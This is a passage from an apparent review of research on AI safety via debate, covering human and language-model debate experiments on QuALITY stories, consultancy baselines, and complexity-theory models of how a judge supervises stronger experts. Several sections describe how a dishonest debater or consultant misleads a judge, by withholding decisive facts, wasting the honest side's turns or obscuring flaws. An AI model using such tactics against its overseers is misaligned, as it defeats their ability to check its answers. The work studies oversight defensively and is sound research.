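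Fok and Weld (2023) propose a general account of such results in *In Search of Verifiability*. They argue that an explanation improves decisions only to the extent that it lets a person verify the answer. In their example, deciding whether a maze has a way out can take a long time, but if an AI draws a path, anyone can check it in seconds. Most explanations of AI advice describe how the system reached its answer, which gives the user nothing to check. In their survey of experiments, Fok and Weld classify the arguments in the New York group's debate research as not allowing verification, and the conversations in Bowman and colleagues' experiment as allowing it.

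The account fits the snippet effect well, since a verbatim quotation with a link to its context is easy to check. The classification of the debates is more questionable, because their judges could also check quotations against the story, and many arguments cited a snippet for every point. The judges often could not check whether a quotation supported the answer, such as whether disliking a gold watch shows humility. The maze example is also limited, because a valid path proves that there is a way out, but a failed path does not prove that there is none. The same limit applies to these stories, since no snippet could prove that *The Snare* has no bounty hunters.

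These findings depend on the judge having a source they can understand. Before the main experiment in *Confirmation bias*, Recchia, Mangat and colleagues (2025) tried two-sided arguments on questions without such a source. They gave 192 people questions about law, medicine and the invented language Lojban, and let them question GPT-3.5, which the researchers described as usually but not always right. Half of the participants first read a model-written argument for each answer. They were right 73 percent of the time, compared with 69 percent for the other participants and 75 percent for the model alone. The researchers found no significant benefit from the arguments.

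Reading the arguments made people trust the model less. On average, the conversation moved people towards the model's answer by the equivalent of going from 50 to about 74 percent confidence if they had read the arguments, and from 50 to 83 percent if they had not. People who had read both arguments were also more accurate on the questions that the model got wrong, as in Si and colleagues' experiment, but the probabilities they gave were less accurate overall.

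In their main experiment, presented at the AAAI conference in 2026, Recchia and colleagues showed 106 freelancers GPT-4's answers to 48 questions on similar subjects and asked them to spend about 20 minutes researching each one online. A quarter of the answers were wrong. Half of the freelancers also received a list of questions that GPT-4 had written, meant to help them test its answer. Those with the list were right 73 percent of the time, and those without it 74 percent. In both groups, research made people more confident in the model's answer even when it was wrong. Several said they had found nothing to contradict the answer and took this as confirmation.

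Experts later reviewed the questions suggested for the answers GPT-4 got wrong, and thought only 39 percent were likely to lead a layperson in a useful direction. The writers in the 2022 studies had a much easier job guiding judges, because the evidence was in a single story, they had read all of it, and a judge needed no special training to understand the lines they picked.

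## What theory says about very short debates

Even if both sides argue perfectly, a short debate can end with the wrong answer. The honest side may run out of turns before it has shown everything the answer depends on, and the dishonest side only has to avoid helping. Theorists had described this problem before 2022, and it is a plausible explanation for the negative results.

### How many rounds a question needs

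Irving and colleagues modeled the human judge as a computer program limited to polynomial time, meaning that the number of steps it takes grows no faster than some fixed power of the question's length. They asked which yes-or-no questions this judge could settle with help from two debaters of unlimited ability. The answer depends on how many statements the debaters make, and each number of statements corresponds to one of a series of classes that computer scientists already used to sort problems by difficulty.

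| Statements | Questions the judge can settle | Class |
|---|---|---|
| None | Those it can answer alone | P |
| One | Those where a true "yes" has a proof it can check | NP |
| Two | Those where a true "yes" has a claim that survives every possible reply | Second level of the polynomial hierarchy |
| Polynomially many | Those that a computer could answer with a polynomial amount of memory, however long it took | PSPACE |

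A completed sudoku is an NP proof because it may be hard to find but is quick to check. The claim that Alaska is the best place for a vacation has no such simple proof, but an opponent can refute it by naming a better place if one exists. If the judge can compare any two destinations, the first debater therefore wins only by naming the best one. Each further statement moves the debate up one level of the polynomial hierarchy, and most complexity theorists believe that each level contains problems the one below does not.

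Irving and colleagues use the example of counting prime numbers to show why some questions need many rounds. Alice states how many primes are below about a million and how many are in the lower half of that range. If her total is wrong, her count for at least one half must be wrong. Bob points to that half, Alice splits it again, and after 20 splits they disagree about a single number, which the judge can check. After only two splits, the disputed range would still contain about 260,000 numbers, so the judge could not tell who was right, even though neither debater had made a poor move.

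The 2022 formats fit this scheme only loosely. The classes describe how the work grows as questions get longer, so a single question about a 5,000-word story doesn't belong to any of them. The scheme also has each statement respond to the one before, but neither writer in the single-turn study saw the other's argument. An honest writer then needs one argument that holds up against anything the opponent might have written. The class for this case is S₂P, which lies between NP and the second level. The two-turn study had four statements per question, but nobody could answer a rebuttal, so it was closer to two separate exchanges, each with a claim and a reply, than to a debate with four rounds.

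In principle, a reply helps when the evidence is that something is missing from the text, such as the bounty hunters in *The Snare*. The honest side can claim that the story never mentions them, and the opponent must then quote a mention or lose. A program following this rule would have decided against the dishonest writer, who offered only context clues, but a person might have given those clues some weight.

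Irving and colleagues expected some questions to be too deep for any debate of practical length, and wanted debaters to be able to win by saying so. Suppose the debaters have 100 moves to settle who would win a board game. If the losing player can last longer than that, the honest answer is that 100 moves are too few, and a debater can prove it by lasting all 100. The writers in 2022 could not give this kind of answer, because each had to defend an assigned one.

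### One fact too many

Kovařík and Carey (2019), in *(When) Is Truth-telling Favored in AI Debate?*, analyse a simpler game in which the debaters reveal facts. The world is a list of features, each with a value between 0 and 1, and the question is about a quantity that depends on some of them. Both debaters know every value. Each states an answer, and then they take turns revealing the value of one feature at a time, until each has revealed N. The judge knows in advance how likely different values are and updates correctly on each revelation. The debater whose answer is closer to the judge's final estimate wins. The error of the debate is the distance between the winning answer and the truth.

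Suppose each debater can reveal N features. If the answer depends on at most N features, optimal debaters always give the true answer, because either could reveal all the relevant features alone. If it depends on N + 1 features, the error can be as large as possible, because the honest debater is one feature short and the opponent has no reason to reveal the missing one.

The smallest case has one round and two relevant features. Suppose the right answer is 1 if features w₁ and w₂ both equal 1, and 0 otherwise, and that both equal 1. The honest debater reveals w₁, and the opponent reveals an irrelevant feature, such as w₃. The judge's conclusion then depends on the prior probability that w₂ equals 1.

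| What the judge expects of each feature | Estimate before the debate | Estimate after it | Error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Any value from 0 to 1, all equally likely | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| 1 with a probability of 1 percent, otherwise 0 | 0.0001 | 0.01 | 0.99 |
| 1 or 0 at even odds | 0.25 | 0.5 | 0.5 |

In the top row, the chance that w₂ is exactly 1 is zero, so the judge remains certain of the wrong answer. If the debaters could choose their answers freely, both would do best to say 0. Kovařík and Carey use this version in their formal proof. Their main text introduces the example with even odds, which gives an error of only one half. The middle row comes from the same calculation and shows that the error approaches its maximum as the missing fact becomes more surprising.

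The average error can also be large. Suppose each of the two features is equally likely to be 0 or 1, and the question is whether exactly one of them is 1. From one feature alone, the judge learns nothing about the answer, so the estimate stays at one half and the error is one half whichever answer is correct.

Debate fails less abruptly when the facts are independent pieces of evidence whose weights add up. The judge's belief is then off only by the difference in weight between the evidence one side left out and the evidence the other left out. If each side omits only a few weak points, the judge will still end up close to the truth.

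A dishonest debater can also waste the other side's turns. In another of Kovařík and Carey's examples, one feature reveals an apparent problem with the right answer and a second feature resolves it. The dishonest debater raises the problem, and the honest debater must use a turn to present the second feature. In a debate of fixed length, a few such exchanges can leave the honest debater no turns for the main case.

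### Reading between the lines

Kovařík and Carey's judge ignores the debaters' reasons for choosing which facts to reveal. In the example with two features, a shrewder judge would ask why the opponent revealed w₃ instead of w₂. If w₂ had been anything other than 1, revealing it would have won the debate, so the opponent's failure to reveal it is good evidence that it is 1. Some judges in the two-turn study's pilot may have reasoned this way when they used the snippets to rule out an answer.

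Even a judge who reasons well can reach the wrong verdict when some facts are missing. In *Debates and Decisions*, the economists Glazer and Rubinstein (2001) analysed a case with five facts, each favouring one of two sides. The side favoured by at least three facts should win. The debaters know all five but may cite only true facts in their own favour, and the judge hears only two facts in total. For each debate format, Glazer and Rubinstein looked for the rule that would lead the judge to the fewest mistakes across all 32 possible combinations of facts.

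If each side cites one fact without knowing what the other will cite, as in a single-turn debate, even the best rule leads to five mistakes. If one side speaks first and the other replies, the best rule leads to three. If only one side speaks and cites two facts, it leads to four. So a reply can improve the verdict without giving the listener any more facts, and two arguments chosen independently by opposing sides can be worse than two from the same side.

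These results require the listener to use a peculiar rule. In the best format with a reply, for example, only fact 2 counts as an answer to fact 1, and only fact 4 counts as an answer to fact 3, though all five facts are equally important. The debaters know the rule, so the listener can infer something about the facts they don't cite from the ones they cite successfully. A listener who only counted facts would hear one from each side in 30 of the 32 combinations and would have to guess, making 15 mistakes on average with or without a reply. In the 2022 experiments, judges read a reply but had to work out for themselves what a good or weak one implied.

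### Longer debates with less to read

The limit of N facts also depends on the rule that debaters can only reveal features. Suppose a debater could instead assert that w₁ and w₂ are both 1, and the judge then checked whichever one the opponent disputed. The check could refute the assertion only if it were false, and an opponent who knew the facts would then pick the false part. One claim, one reply and one check would settle the question even if it depended on a thousand features. Kovařík and Carey thought such broader claims were probably critical to the success of debate, and suggested adding them to the model.

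*Debate is efficient with your time* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2026) uses a similar idea to measure the judge's work. It defines debate query complexity as the smallest number of bits that a judge must inspect, from the question or the transcript, to be sure of the right verdict. The definition sets no limit on the transcript's length.

Their main technique is cross-examination. Alice writes down the result of every step in a long computation, and Bob either accepts it or points to one step that does not follow from its two inputs. The judge reads Bob's pointer, Alice's result for that step and the two inputs, which is at most log₂ m + 3 bits for a computation with m steps. With 1,048,576 steps, the judge reads 23 bits of a transcript that is more than a million bits long.

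Brown-Cohen and colleagues prove that for every problem debate can efficiently decide, the number of bits the judge must read grows only with the logarithm of the question's length. Doubling the question's length therefore adds at most a fixed number of bits. When the answer depends on every bit of the question, no method can do much better.

The length of a debate and the amount the judge reads can vary separately. Cross-examination makes the debate longer so that the judge can read less. In the 2022 studies, both increased together because each rebuttal gave the judge more text to read. An honest debater could have used a rebuttal to tell the judge to ignore everything else and check a single line. But checking one line settles the debate only if the opposing case consists of steps that the judge can check separately, which is rarely true of an 85-word argument about a character's humility.

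### What the models assume

Irving and colleagues, like Brown-Cohen and colleagues, assume that the debaters have unlimited computing power, so an honest debater always finds the flaw in a false argument. *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (2025) calls this assumption too strong. Li, Xun and colleagues (2026), in *How to Have a Sensitive Debate*, drop it and ask how much work an honest debater must do to find a flaw.

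In their example, a claim is true if most of the published papers on a subject support it. If Alice says that two thirds do and the claim is false, she must be wrong about at least a quarter of the papers she counts in her favour. If Bob checks ten of these at random, he has about a 94 percent chance of finding a mistake. But if Alice says that 50 out of 99 papers support the claim, a single mistake would overturn it, and Bob may have to check all 50. Li and colleagues therefore let Bob win by showing that Alice's case depends on too narrow a margin. In some of the interpretive questions in QuALITY, one answer may likewise be only slightly better supported than the other.

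The assumptions about the judge are harder to relax. Li and colleagues note that all earlier theoretical work on debate treats human judgment as a black box that the debaters and the protocol can consult but not inspect. The theorems assume that its answers to small questions are correct, but real judges may reject a correct step. Irving and colleagues worried that an honest argument could rest on a premise that both debaters accept but the judge does not. The debaters would then have no reason to argue about it. This could easily happen when two writers have read a story and the judge has not.

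A turn in the theoretical models also differs from a turn in the 2022 studies. A writer in the single-turn study could attach three quotations and add their own claims, so one turn was closer to three rounds of Kovařík and Carey's game than to one. By Kovařík and Carey's reasoning, a single turn should have been enough for any question that depends on three or fewer quotable facts, such as the hard questions that QuALITY's annotators thought readers could answer from a sentence or two.

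For those questions, however, the snippets alone would have been enough for an ideal judge, who sees what every quotation implies. Arguments can help only a judge who misses some of those implications, and Kovařík and Carey's basic model doesn't include one. The model would therefore predict that adding arguments to the same quotations doesn't help, however long the debate. The judges in 2022 could also search the story for a fact that the honest writer had no room to include. When they still chose the wrong answer, they may have lacked a fact or misread one they had, and the models can't be used to determine which.

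The failure of the second turn doesn't show whether length was the problem either. If a question depends on five facts and each turn has room for three, two turns should be enough for a perfect judge, but if it depends on 20, a second turn may change nothing. Nobody counted the facts behind each question, so the debates may still have been too short.

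## The 2023 redesign: hidden text, open length and a judge who asks questions

The New York group began testing debates with no fixed length in the autumn of 2022 and ran the full experiment from February to August 2023. Michael and colleagues reported that people who judged these debates picked the right answer 84 percent of the time, compared with 74 percent for people who questioned a single expert. The stories and questions still came from QuALITY, but the group had changed almost everything else, including what they compared debate with.

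### How a debate ran

Judges saw the question, two possible answers, and whatever the debaters chose to tell or show them, but they could not read the story. The stories were all fiction, so general knowledge helped little, and in 91 percent of debates the judge started within five percentage points of even odds.

The judge went first, giving a probability for each answer and any initial thoughts. Both debaters then wrote opening statements without seeing each other's. From then on the judge and the two debaters took turns, so the debaters could answer each other directly. Dishonest debaters often took longer to write, so the judge saw a round's statements only when both were finished.

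A statement could have up to 750 characters, including up to 250 of quotation. The software highlighted verified quotations, so the judge knew they were word for word. It also listed them in a side panel in the order they appear in the story.

On each later turn the judge could ask questions, explain how they understood the dispute, or demand proof of a particular point. They also updated their probabilities, which the debaters could see, and chose whether to stop or go another round. An honest debater could therefore find out what the judge had misunderstood.

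### The judge's score

At the end, the judge received a score of

log₂ p − 0.05t,

where p is the final probability they gave to the right answer and t is the number of times they chose to continue. A judge who stops at even odds without continuing scores −1. One who is 99 percent sure of the wrong answer scores about −6.6, so confident mistakes are very costly. With a logarithmic score, judges get the best long-run average by reporting exactly what they believe. The 2022 payoffs had given them little reason to distinguish moderate from full confidence.

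The length penalty exists because debaters in an endless debate would eventually quote the whole story, and the judge could then just read it. The penalty is fairly small. A well-calibrated judge who is 90 percent sure can expect a score of −0.47 by stopping, and another round is worth the penalty if it leaves them at least 91.5 percent sure. An undecided judge would need to end up about 63 percent sure of one answer.

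Each debater's score was log₂ of the probability that the judge gave to their answer. The score had no penalty for length, because a debater who expected to lose might otherwise have argued badly to end the debate sooner. Everyone earned an hourly wage regardless of score, and the researchers ranked participants on leaderboards to motivate them.

### A debate about an arms sale

Michael and colleagues print a debate about the story *The Cool War*, in which a Russian spy named Pashkov sells small arms to two Cubans. The question is why he sells them the weapons. The right answer is that he wanted to use the Cubans as scapegoats for his own plans, and the wrong one is that he wanted them to cause trouble for the Americans.

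The honest debater opened with a passage in which the authorities have arrested two Cuban agents and found a cache of small arms, and the Cubans complain that a "fat little Russian" has framed them. The dishonest debater quoted Pashkov telling the Cubans that his side favours "any disturbance close to the United States". The judge gave the wrong answer a 70 percent probability, partly from mistakenly believing that the honest debater's evidence "didn't mention arms at all". The honest debater pointed out in the next round that it did, and the judge later admitted the mistake.

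The judge also asked whether Pashkov was the fat little Russian, and the honest debater quoted him describing himself as short and fat. After two rounds, the judge gave the right answer a 60 percent probability and asked exactly how Pashkov had framed the Cubans. The honest debater quoted a line in which Pashkov, having taken an invoice from the Cubans, leaves it in a stolen car. The judge had also twice asked the dishonest debater to quote the whole conversation about the sale. When the debater eventually quoted more of it, the extract showed Pashkov slipping the invoice into his pocket. The judge ended the debate with a 99 percent probability on the right answer.

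| When the judge stops | Probability on the right answer | Score |
|---|---|---|
| Before any statements | 0.50 | −1.00 |
| After the opening statements | 0.30 | −1.74 |
| After the second round | 0.60 | −0.79 |
| After the third round | 0.99 | −0.11 |

This judge would have chosen the wrong answer under the single-turn format, and would have only slightly favoured the right one after two turns. Another judge questioned a single expert defending the wrong answer to the same question, and did not reach the right one. The researchers say they picked these transcripts because they were interesting, so the transcripts show how the format can work rather than how it usually does.

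### What the changes were meant to fix

Michael and colleagues suggest that the earlier experiments found no benefit because the debates had a fixed length, the judge had no contact with the debaters, and the judge had access to the story.

The researchers' point about length is mainly about incentives. A writer in the two-turn study faced at most one rebuttal, but in 2023 the judge could always ask for another round, so a debater who lied always risked exposure. The researchers thought this might have made arguments more honest and informative, and given judges better grounds for trusting a claim that nobody had refuted. The debates were not very long, averaging 2.7 rounds and about 3,600 characters, or some 600 words, from both debaters together, including quotations. The single-turn study had allowed up to 2,500 characters per question.

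The group decided to let judges ask questions after piloting debates in which the judge stayed silent and the debaters took turns until both agreed to stop. Debaters could not tell whether they had answered a point well enough, and their opponents could bait them into arguing it again. Judges sometimes had basic confusions that nobody cleared up. Many of these debates also ended too early because honest debaters overestimated the strength of their case, since someone who has read a story easily forgets how little the judge knows about it.

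This is useful experience, but the researchers give no accuracy figures for the pilots, and some of the participants were researchers on the project. The silent format also let the debaters decide when to stop. Some of the problems might have disappeared if the judge could demand another round, even without being able to ask questions.

The group also used the pilots to decide the speaking order. A debater who opened alone could frame the whole question, and a dishonest debater who went second could build a story around the honest argument, so the group made the openings simultaneous. Debaters alternated afterwards because this made the argument easier to follow.

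Michael and colleagues suspected that judges in 2022 paid little attention to the arguments because they had learned more from skimming the story than they could from the snippets and arguments. The judges' short reading times in the single-turn study fit this explanation. Michael and colleagues say that both earlier studies gave judges 90 seconds with the passage, but that limit applied only to the single-turn study. Parrish and colleagues allowed up to five minutes per judgment in the two-turn study, which makes the explanation more plausible there.

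Hiding the text also brings the experiment closer to its purpose, because someone supervising a system that knows far more than they do could not catch up by skimming for a few minutes.

### A single expert who may be lying

Once the story is hidden, a judge without help can only guess, so almost any informative procedure will beat 50 percent. *A Benchmark for Scalable Oversight Protocols* (2025) calls this the weak baseline problem. The New York group wanted a baseline that was harder to beat, so in June 2023 they developed a procedure they called consultancy.

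In consultancy, the judge questioned one expert, who had read the story and argued for the right answer half the time and the wrong answer the other half. The judge could see which answer the expert was defending but not whether it was correct. A dishonest consultant couldn't just refuse to answer questions, because the judge would become suspicious and choose the other answer. Consultants could write and quote twice as much per turn as a debater, so the limit on how much judges saw per round was the same in both procedures. The judge again decided when to stop.

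The researchers meant consultancy to represent a worst case of reinforcement learning from human feedback, in which an expert tries to mislead the judge half the time. *Empirical Progress on Debate*, a later talk about this line of work, describes the experiment as the first to use consultancy as a baseline for debate. Carro and colleagues were still using it in 2026.

Several researchers have since objected that consultancy is too easy to beat. A judge who always believes the consultant scores only 50%, because the experimenters assign the consultant the wrong answer half the time. *On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs* (2024) calls consultancy a probably weak baseline for this reason. Recchia and colleagues point out that supervisors are likely to know that the system is usually right and be tempted to defer to it, a problem that consultancy leaves out. Elasky, Nakasako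 and Goyal (2026), in *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models*, add that a consultant may be artificially weak when it has to defend an answer it would not have chosen. They and some other researchers let the expert choose which answer to defend.

The even split has a practical advantage, since it gives the experimenters as many dishonest consultants to study as honest ones. In 2023, human consultants who defended the wrong answer convinced the judge 40 percent of the time.

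### The results

The group collected 413 debates and consultancies. People judged all of them, but GPT-4 acted as the debaters or the consultant in some.

| | Human debate | Human consultancy | AI debate | AI consultancy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Number judged | 154 | 96 | 87 | 76 |
| Right answers (%) | 84 | 74 | 78 | 80 |
| Average rounds | 2.7 | 4.0 | 3.8 | 4.2 |
| Average judge score | −0.89 | −1.24 | −1.20 | −1.16 |

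With human experts, debate beat consultancy by ten points (p = 0.04). It also took fewer rounds (p < 0.0001) and revealed less of the story to judges, an average of 3.5 percent compared with 5.8 percent in consultancy. With GPT-4, debate showed no sign of an advantage. GPT-4 quoted less than half as much per round as people did, often repeated quotations, and was poor at defending wrong answers.

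The researchers put the highest achievable accuracy at about 92.5 percent, because the debaters, who knew the stories, thought some official answers were arguable or wrong. So judges who had seen only a thirtieth of a story came within about nine points of that maximum.

The judges' confidence was less reliable. When judges of human debates were at least 95 percent sure, they were right 88 percent of the time. Their average score of −0.89 was only slightly better than the −1 they would have scored by stopping at even odds before reading anything. If every judge had given their favoured answer a flat 84 percent, the average would have been about −0.63 before the penalty for length. Without that penalty, which averaged at most 0.14, their actual score was about −0.75 at best. The judges' own probabilities were therefore less informative than a fixed 84 percent, mainly because judges were sometimes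 very sure of a wrong answer. Bowman put the share of debates in which the judge confidently chose the wrong answer at 6 or 7 percent, so the group was still some way from debates that end only in right answers and draws.

Michael and colleagues reviewed every mistake and recorded what had gone wrong, often listing several causes for the same one. The published percentages correspond to 24 mistaken verdicts in debates and 25 in consultancies. In six of those 24 debates, the judge had stopped after one round. In another two, the judge changed their mind and stopped before anyone could challenge the new reasoning. In 11, the honest debater had failed to use important evidence from the story, and in nine the judge had missed a clear argument from the honest side.

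A judge who stops after the opening statements has in effect judged a single-turn debate. If all eight premature verdicts had been correct, accuracy would have been about 90 percent. The researchers suggest requiring an extra round when a judge would otherwise stop this early. But they do not report how many correct verdicts also came after a single round, so one-round debates may have been no less accurate than longer ones, perhaps because judges mostly stopped early on easy questions.

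### Two studies with different baselines

The 2022 and 2023 studies made comparisons too different for the 2023 result to count as a reversal of the earlier failures with one or two turns. In 2022, Parrish and colleagues tested whether arguments help someone who already has quotations from both sides and some time with the story. In 2023, the group tested whether hearing two opposing experts is better than hearing one who may be lying. Arguments could fail to help in the first case even if hearing a second expert helps in the other.

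In 2023, Michael and colleagues did not include a third group of judges who saw only the quotations from both debaters, without the arguments or a chance to ask questions. If such a group had also been right 84 percent of the time, the arguments would have contributed nothing, as in 2022. Debate would still have beaten consultancy, because a consultant defending the wrong answer leaves out the quotations that count against it.

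Quotations could plausibly explain much of the judges' accuracy in 2023. An average debate that year revealed a little under 1,000 characters of the story. In the single-turn study, the snippets for a question averaged as much as 1,200 characters, so judges without arguments may have started with as much quoted text as the 2023 judges had at the end. In the two-turn study, judges with snippets and the story were right on 81 to 83 percent of the questions they answered, close to the 84 percent for debate in 2023. The questions and judges were different, and Michael and colleagues warn against comparing the accuracy figures directly, but the similarity gives no reason to assume that judges would have done much worse with quotations alone.

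The mistakes in consultancy also suggest that debate helps by bringing out evidence. In 13 of the 25, the judge failed to get a crucial piece of evidence out of a dishonest consultant. In a debate, an opponent who had read the story would have quoted it. Elasky and colleagues likewise suspect that when the story is hidden from the judge, some of the gains from debate come from finding evidence rather than from helping the judge check an answer.

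There is also some evidence that the arguments mattered. Judges in consultancy saw more of the story and still did worse, so the amount of quoted text cannot explain the difference. Michael and colleagues think that a claim becomes more believable when an informed opponent has had the chance to refute it and hasn't. Debaters could then rely on such claims, whereas a consultant had to support everything with quotations. If so, the debaters' arguments helped judges in a way that quotations alone could not. But quotations chosen by two opposing sides may also be more useful than a larger number chosen by one, and the experiment cannot separate these explanations.

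*Training Language Models to Win Debates with Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy*, a later study by some of the same researchers, suggests that hearing both sides matters a great deal. On its hard questions, a single consultant was nine points behind debate, while two consultants arguing separately for the two answers came within four points of it.

The 2022 arguments might well have looked helpful too if they had been compared with a single expert who might be dishonest. Carro and colleagues summarise the two sets of results by saying that short debates failed and that debate later succeeded when the judge could not see the text. Their summary is accurate, but a reader could easily miss that the baseline also changed.

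### Everything else that changed

Even with the same baseline, it would be hard to tell which change had made the difference.

| | Single-turn study | Two-turn study | 2023 study |
|---|---|---|---|
| Judge's access to the story | 90 seconds | Up to five minutes per judgment | Quotations only |
| Statements per side | One | Two | As many as the judge wanted, 2.7 on average |
| Questions from the judge | No | No | Yes |
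| Verdict | One of two answers | Seven-point scale with an option to abstain | Probability |
| Debaters | Freelance writers | Freelance writers | Mostly student competitive debaters, plus researchers |
| Judges | Crowdworkers | Selected freelancers | The same people as the debaters |
| Judge's reward | Payment per task and bonuses | Bonuses for right answers, penalties for wrong ones | Hourly wage and a leaderboard |
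| Compared with | Snippets and the story, or the story alone | Snippets and the story | One expert, wrong half the time |

The participants were probably an important part of the redesign. Of the 19, 12 were undergraduates on New York University's debate team with at least a year of competitive experience, six were members of the research team, and one was a master's student who had spent six years studying Jewish legal reasoning. Everyone both debated and judged. A judge who has defended wrong answers knows what tricks to expect, and the crowdworkers of 2022 had no such practice. The participants also attended regular feedback sessions to discuss debates that had gone wrong. Bowman recalled students coming in for several hours a week over several months.

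The group also chose its questions more strictly. It used only questions that met QuALITY's definition of hard and that every careful reader had answered correctly, and it excluded any that were answerable from a sentence or two of the story. All the stories came from Project Gutenberg, and the wrong answer was always the option that careful readers had most often named as the best distractor.

Bare snippets should be most useful, and arguments most redundant, on questions that a single quotation could settle. In a comparison without such questions, debate might have done better against snippets than it did in 2022.

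### How strong the 2023 result is

In November 2023, the AI Alignment Forum post *Debate helps supervise human experts* (habryka, 2023) linked to the paper. One commenter called the headline result close to nothing, noting that the study had four settings and the only significant difference in accuracy between any two of them had a p-value of 0.04. The commenter suspected that academic incentives had led the researchers to present a mediocre or negative result as promising, but was glad that somebody had run the experiment.

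Julian Michael, the paper's first author, replied that he considered the result positive and would have said so if it were not. He noted that some of his co-authors had published two papers with negative results in their titles. The group had not corrected for the number of comparisons, he wrote, because human debate versus human consultancy was the one comparison where they had expected a clear difference. He would have liked more data, but each debate took about two person-hours. He also expected the benefit of debate to be small, because the debaters' only advantage was knowing a story that takes half an hour to read, and because a persistent judge can learn a lot from a dishonest consultant.

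Michael's answer on multiple comparisons is reasonable if the group chose this comparison beforehand, but the evidence is still thin. The published figures are consistent with 130 right answers in 154 debates and 71 in 96 consultancies. If one of those 130 verdicts had been wrong, the p-value would have been about 0.06. A 95 percent interval for the difference runs from roughly zero to 21 points, so the true advantage could be large or negligible.

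The data collection adds some uncertainty that the p-value does not capture. Debates began in February and consultancies only in June, when the participants had practised debate for months but were still learning how to question a consultant. However, they were also more experienced judges in general by then, which should have helped them in consultancy. The pool of participants also changed over the summer. The difference remained just significant (p = 0.0487) when Michael and colleagues adjusted for who was judging, but this adjustment does not account for practice.

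A second author replied that he and Michael had together judged 36 human debates and been right in all of them. He took this as a sign that careful judges could reach 90 percent or more, since many mistakes in debates were avoidable, while mistakes in consultancy more often happened because the consultant had outmanoeuvred the judge. But this also means that two researchers supplied more than a quarter of the correct debate verdicts. Everybody else was right in 94 of 118 debates, or about 80 percent. The paper does not give consultancy accuracy without these two judges, so the gap for the remaining participants could be larger or smaller than ten points.

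The paper's abstract also reports evidence that debate gets better and consultancy worse as the experts become more skilled. When human experts replaced GPT-4, accuracy rose from 78 to 84 percent in debate and fell from 80 to 74 percent in consultancy. By a rough calculation, a contrast at least this large would occur by chance about one time in eight if skill made no difference to the gap between debate and consultancy. This is weak evidence at best, although it is the result that supporters of debate would most like to see, because they hope the method will keep working as AI systems improve.

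The researchers drew different lessons from the remaining mistakes. In the paper and on the forum, they described many as fixable with better training or more patience. Bowman, speaking a few weeks later, found the 84 percent result both reassuring and worrying. The students had worked hard on the task for months and still made confident mistakes, and he warned in his slides that there might be few easy improvements left on QuALITY.

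## Later tests of turns and judge questions

After the single-turn study, Christiano expected debates with several turns to handle QuALITY's hard questions, and Bowman expected careless judging to do less harm in them. The 2023 debates went well, but the New York group had changed so much at once that nobody could tell how much the extra turns or the judge's questions had contributed. Later researchers varied the turns and the questions separately. Most of them used language models as judges to save time and money, so their results are only indirect evidence about human judges.

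### People judging three-round debates

The best evidence about human judges comes from *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers*, published in 2024. Khan and colleagues had GPT-4-Turbo play both debaters in three-round debates about QuALITY stories that the judge could not see. The model drafted 16 versions of each statement, and the researchers used the one that a copy of the same model rated most persuasive. The debaters wrote simultaneously in each round, so they could respond only to earlier rounds. Each statement was limited to 150 words, so a whole debate had at most 900 words. Software marked each quotation as verified or unverified.

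The researchers started with 30 judges and kept the 21 who agreed most with one another and gave the best explanations. These judges were right in 88 percent of debates and 78 percent of consultancies. People who saw only the question and the two answers were right 60 percent of the time.

The 60 percent figure comes from a separate run with 24 questions, and the debates covered 47 others. Some questions give away more than others through their wording, so the 28-point gap is only approximate, but it is too large to blame on an unlucky choice of questions. Even if all the judges of each question had picked the same answer, so that each question supplied only one independent result, the gap would be about two and a half times its standard error.

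Christiano's guess that longer debates could handle these questions therefore looks right. People who had never seen the story did about as well as QuALITY's careful readers, who get 89 percent of the hard questions right. The comparison slightly favors the debates, because Khan and colleagues used only questions that every careful reader had answered correctly. The debates also came closer to Bowman's standard that every debate should end in the right answer or a draw. Discarding verdicts below 75 percent confidence left 65 percent of the verdicts on debates without judge questions, and 94 percent of those were right. In the two-turn study, about one in six answers was wrong even under the stricter payoffs.

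Every one of these debates had three rounds, so the experiment does not show whether judges needed all three. A survey answered by 16 of the 21 judges after an early batch of debates gives a few hints. None said they usually decided after the first round, and seven thought more than three rounds would be useful. Thirteen said they relied mostly on quotations. So these judges usually kept an open mind after the first round, but they may still have reached the same verdicts they would have reached then.

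### Letting the judge ask questions

In some debates, judges could comment or ask a question after each of the first two rounds. Judges were equally accurate in these interactive debates and in the fixed ones. This surprised Khan and colleagues, because judges can use questions to direct the debaters to whatever is still unclear.

The test was large enough to make a big benefit unlikely, but not a small one. The published error rates imply roughly 490 debates in the final experiment. If half were interactive, the 95 percent margin on the difference in accuracy was about

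1.96 × √(2 × 0.88 × 0.12 / 245) ≈ 0.058,

or 5.8 percentage points. The true margin is probably wider, because several judges saw the same questions.

The judges' mistakes suggest why their questions had so little effect. The researchers read every debate that ended in a wrong verdict and recorded the causes, often more than one per debate.

| Cause | Share of mistaken debate verdicts (%) |
|---|---|
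| The honest debater chose poor quotations | 67 |
| The honest debater did not answer the opponent properly | 26 |
| The right answer was hard to demonstrate with quotations | 26 |
| The judge misread the debate or missed key evidence | 25 |
| The right answer required large inferences beyond the text | 14 |
| The honest debater did not address the judge's questions | 5 |

Debaters rarely ignored a question, but they often failed to find the line in the story that would have settled it, and a judge who has not read the story cannot ask for that line specifically. The table also partly supports Barnes's concern about answers that are hard to justify, even though the questions had passed a strict filter. Careless reading by judges still contributed to a quarter of the mistakes, even with three rounds.

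Interaction lowered accuracy in tests with models as judges. Elasky and colleagues tried judge questions in preliminary runs with a newer model, found no significant effect, and left them out of their main experiments. *On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs*, a Google DeepMind paper, did not test interactive debate because Khan and colleagues had found no benefit. The case against judge questions thus depends heavily on one experiment with people, in which the model debaters often missed the best evidence.

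Human debaters may make better use of questions. In the 2023 debate about Pashkov's arms sale, the judge's questions led the honest debater to a crucial quotation. Nobody has published a comparison of fixed and interactive debates between people, so the 2023 group's reasons for letting judges speak are plausible but untested.

### Adding rounds for model judges

Khan and colleagues also varied the length of debates, with models as judges. They ran debates of up to six rounds and found that judges were most accurate after one or two. GPT-3.5-Turbo, a weaker judge, became markedly less accurate after the second round, while GPT-4-Turbo's accuracy held steady. The researchers still used three rounds in their main experiments so that a debater could criticise the opponent in the second round and respond to criticism in the third. They also wanted to stop judges from deciding too early, as some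 had in 2023.

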